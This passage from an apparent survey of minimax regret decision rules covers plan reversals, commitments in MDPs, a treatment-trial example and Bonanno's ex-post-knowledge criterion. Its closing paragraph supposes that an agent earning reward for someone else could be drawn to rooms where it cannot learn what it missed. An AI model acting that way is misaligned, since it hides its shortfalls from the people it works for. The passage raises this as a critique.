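A defender of minimax regret can reply that Z is relevant because it shows how much the agent would miss by entering X if r8 were true, even though the rewards in X and Y have not changed. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further, using failures of independence to identify perceived ambiguity, or uncertainty without definite probabilities. An agent that maximised expected value under one fixed prior would not switch from X to Y when Z became available. The defender's reply explains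 the switch, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about the reward the agent receives.

### Changing course when a door closes

With the same numbers, an agent can abandon its own plan. Suppose one door at the start leads to Z and another leads to a hall, with X and Y at its far end. All the doors are one-way, and the agent again cannot randomise. Y has the lowest maximum regret, so the agent enters the hall to reach it. Z is now out of reach, but the agent has learned nothing new about the rewards. If it recalculates regret using only X and Y, X has a maximum regret of 4 and Y has 6, so it goes to X instead. Measured from the start, with Z included, going to X has a maximum regret of 7, compared with 6 for the original plan.

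*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) explains procrastination with the example of a student who has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. The payoffs below are illustrative and satisfy the paper's conditions.

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Play both days | 1 | 7 | 7 |

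The student plays on the first day and plans to study on the second. By then, studying on both days is no longer possible. Among the remaining options, studying has a maximum regret of 4 and playing has a maximum regret of 2, so the student plays again.

Halpern and Leung show that these reversals disappear if the agent learns nothing new and keeps forgone options in the comparison. In the hall, Y then still has a regret of 6 and X still has a regret of 7, so the agent continues to Y. They also show that an agent that ignores forgone options cannot, in general, avoid reversals. Suppose a second building has the same hall but no room Z, so the best plan there is to enter X. An agent that considers only what lies ahead must make the same choice in both halls, so it departs from its plan in one of them.

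A consequentialist would reply that only the available options should matter. Z is no longer available, and the rewards in X and Y are the same however the agent got there. Halpern and Leung cite the economist Mark Machina, who describes this as snipping off the rest of the decision tree at the current point. The reply is reasonable for an agent that finds itself in the hall unexpectedly. But when an agent making its first choice expects to replan in this way, it can't count on reaching Y. It can only reach X or Z, which each have a maximum regret of 7, whereas an agent that could commit to Y would have a maximum regret of 6.

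An agent that randomizes to minimize its maximum regret has to commit to the result of the coin flip. Suppose the agent in the original corridor flips its weighted coin, gets A, and recalculates before going in. Entering A now has a maximum regret of 10, while flipping again has 0.91. But if it flips again whenever the coin picks A, it always ends up in B, and its maximum regret is 1 instead of 0.91.

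#### Promises to others

An agent can also bind itself by making a promise. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) defines a commitment as a promise to another agent to be in certain states at a given time with at least a given probability, whichever of several MDPs is the true one. The agent minimises its maximum regret among the policies that keep the promise, and it measures regret only against policies that also keep it.

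Replanning with the original probability can fail. In one example, the agent promises to reach a state D within two steps with probability at least 0.8. If chance takes it to a state C after one step, no policy can get it from there to D with that probability, although its original policy keeps the promise on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore update the promise before each new plan:

1. For each MDP that still fits the observations, the agent calculates the probability that its present policy would keep the promise from the current state.
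2. It requires the new policy to reach at least that probability.
3. It recalculates the best attainable value from the current state under the same requirement, and minimises maximum regret again.

The old policy always meets the requirement, so a suitable new policy always exists, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the promise holds overall.

They tested this on a problem with two states, each with one action whose reward the agent had to discover. The agent was committed to finishing in the first state. Over 13 steps, the replanning agent had a maximum regret of 5, compared with 21 for an agent that minimised its immediate regret at each step. The best policy designed for a single set of rewards had a maximum regret of 31.

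The proof guarantees that the agent keeps its promise, but not that its regret stays within the original limit. If the agent in the hall has promised to be in Y, it goes to Y. If it has promised only to be in X or Y, the third step removes Z from the comparison, and the agent switches to X as before.

When nothing is random, an agent can use new information and still keep its original limit on regret. It rules out reward functions that contradict its observations, but still measures regret against the best values it could have attained from the start. It can always continue with its current plan, so its maximum regret never rises. For example, if a sign in the hall showed that r7 was the true reward function, the agent would go to X and have no regret.

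#### Changing the plan after seeing data

Keeping forgone options does not always prevent a change of plan when the agent's uncertainty includes probabilities. Halpern and Leung give a version of the exam in which the student considers two probability distributions and gives one less weight. Before the first day, planning to study on the second day has a maximum weighted regret of 1, against 1.2 for planning to play. If the student then learns that the exam is hard, the regrets are 1 for studying and 0.6 for playing. If the exam is easy, they are 2.5 and 1.5. The student therefore plays on the second day either way, despite having planned to study. A condition called rectangularity prevents this. Roughly, it requires the student's set of beliefs to include every combination of a view about what they will learn and a view about what would follow from it. Halpern and Leung note that beliefs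 often don't meet this condition in practice.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe a similar problem in choosing between two medical treatments. Each patient in a trial gets one of them by a fair coin flip. The minimax regret rule for this design calculates

N₁(ȳ₁ − ½) − N₀(ȳ₀ − ½),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of patients on the new and old treatments and ȳ₁ and ȳ₀ are the success rates. It picks the new treatment if the result is positive. Suppose 99 of 100 patients succeed on the new treatment and 550 of 1,000 on the old one. The result is 49 − 50 = −1, so the rule picks the old treatment, despite success rates of 99% and 55%.

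The rule minimises the worst expected regret over all the data that might appear, and is optimal for a least favourable prior. Lim and Park prove that under every such prior the two success rates differ by the same amount, about 2.3 percentage points in this case. The observed gap is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2, so few people would stand by the rule after seeing the data. Fair coin flips would almost never produce such a lopsided trial, which weakens the example. But in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule rejected treatments that a standard test would accept, and did so often enough to matter, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

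Their solution is to minimise worst-case regret separately for each possible set of data, using only the beliefs the decision maker would hold after seeing it. These might include every pair of success rates within a confidence region, in which case the decision maker here would choose the new treatment. The resulting plan is consistent by construction, but the method needs a rule for turning data into beliefs, which ordinary minimax regret does not. It also wouldn't help in the hall, where the problem comes from losing an option.

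### Regret when the truth never comes out

Ordinary regret assumes that a comparison with the best policy makes sense even if nobody ever learns which reward was true. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, counts regret only if the decision maker ends up knowing that some specific other action would have been better. That action must be at least as good in every state that still seems possible, and strictly better in at least one. In the main example, the decision maker learns only how much money they receive:

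| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Ordinary maximum regret | Bonanno's maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | $10 | $10 | $2 | 20 | 5 |
| a₂ | $1 | $30 | $1 | 9 | 9 |
| a₃ | $4 | $18 | $7 | 12 | 12 |

Ordinary minimax regret picks a₂, but Bonanno's version picks a₁. Under his version, someone who takes a₁ and receives $10 has no regret, because they cannot tell whether the state is 1, where a₁ was best, or 2, where a₂ would have paid $20 more. Someone who takes a₂ and receives $1 does have regret, because they know that both other actions would have paid more.

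Bonanno also allows for less pessimism by giving weight α to the largest regret and 1 − α to the smallest. In this example, a₁ remains the choice only if α is at least 1/2, and a₂ is the choice if α is smaller.

The approach fits evidence about how people make decisions. In one experiment that Bonanno cites, job recruits negotiated over a signing bonus without knowing exactly what their best alternative was worth. They were more likely to accept a low offer if reaching an agreement meant they would never find out the alternative's value.

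Bonanno's criterion is less suitable for an agent that is supposed to earn reward for someone else. In the corridor with r1 and r2, an agent that cannot randomise and never observes reward has no regret by this criterion after entering either room, because each room is better under one candidate reward function. Only waiting forever counts as a mistake, since entering either room would have been at least as good. Yet entering A loses 10 per step if r2 is true. If the agent can see the reward in the room it enters, the possible regrets are again 10 for A and 1 for B, so it enters B. An agent that used this criterion could therefore have an incentive to choose rooms where it cannot find out what it has missed.
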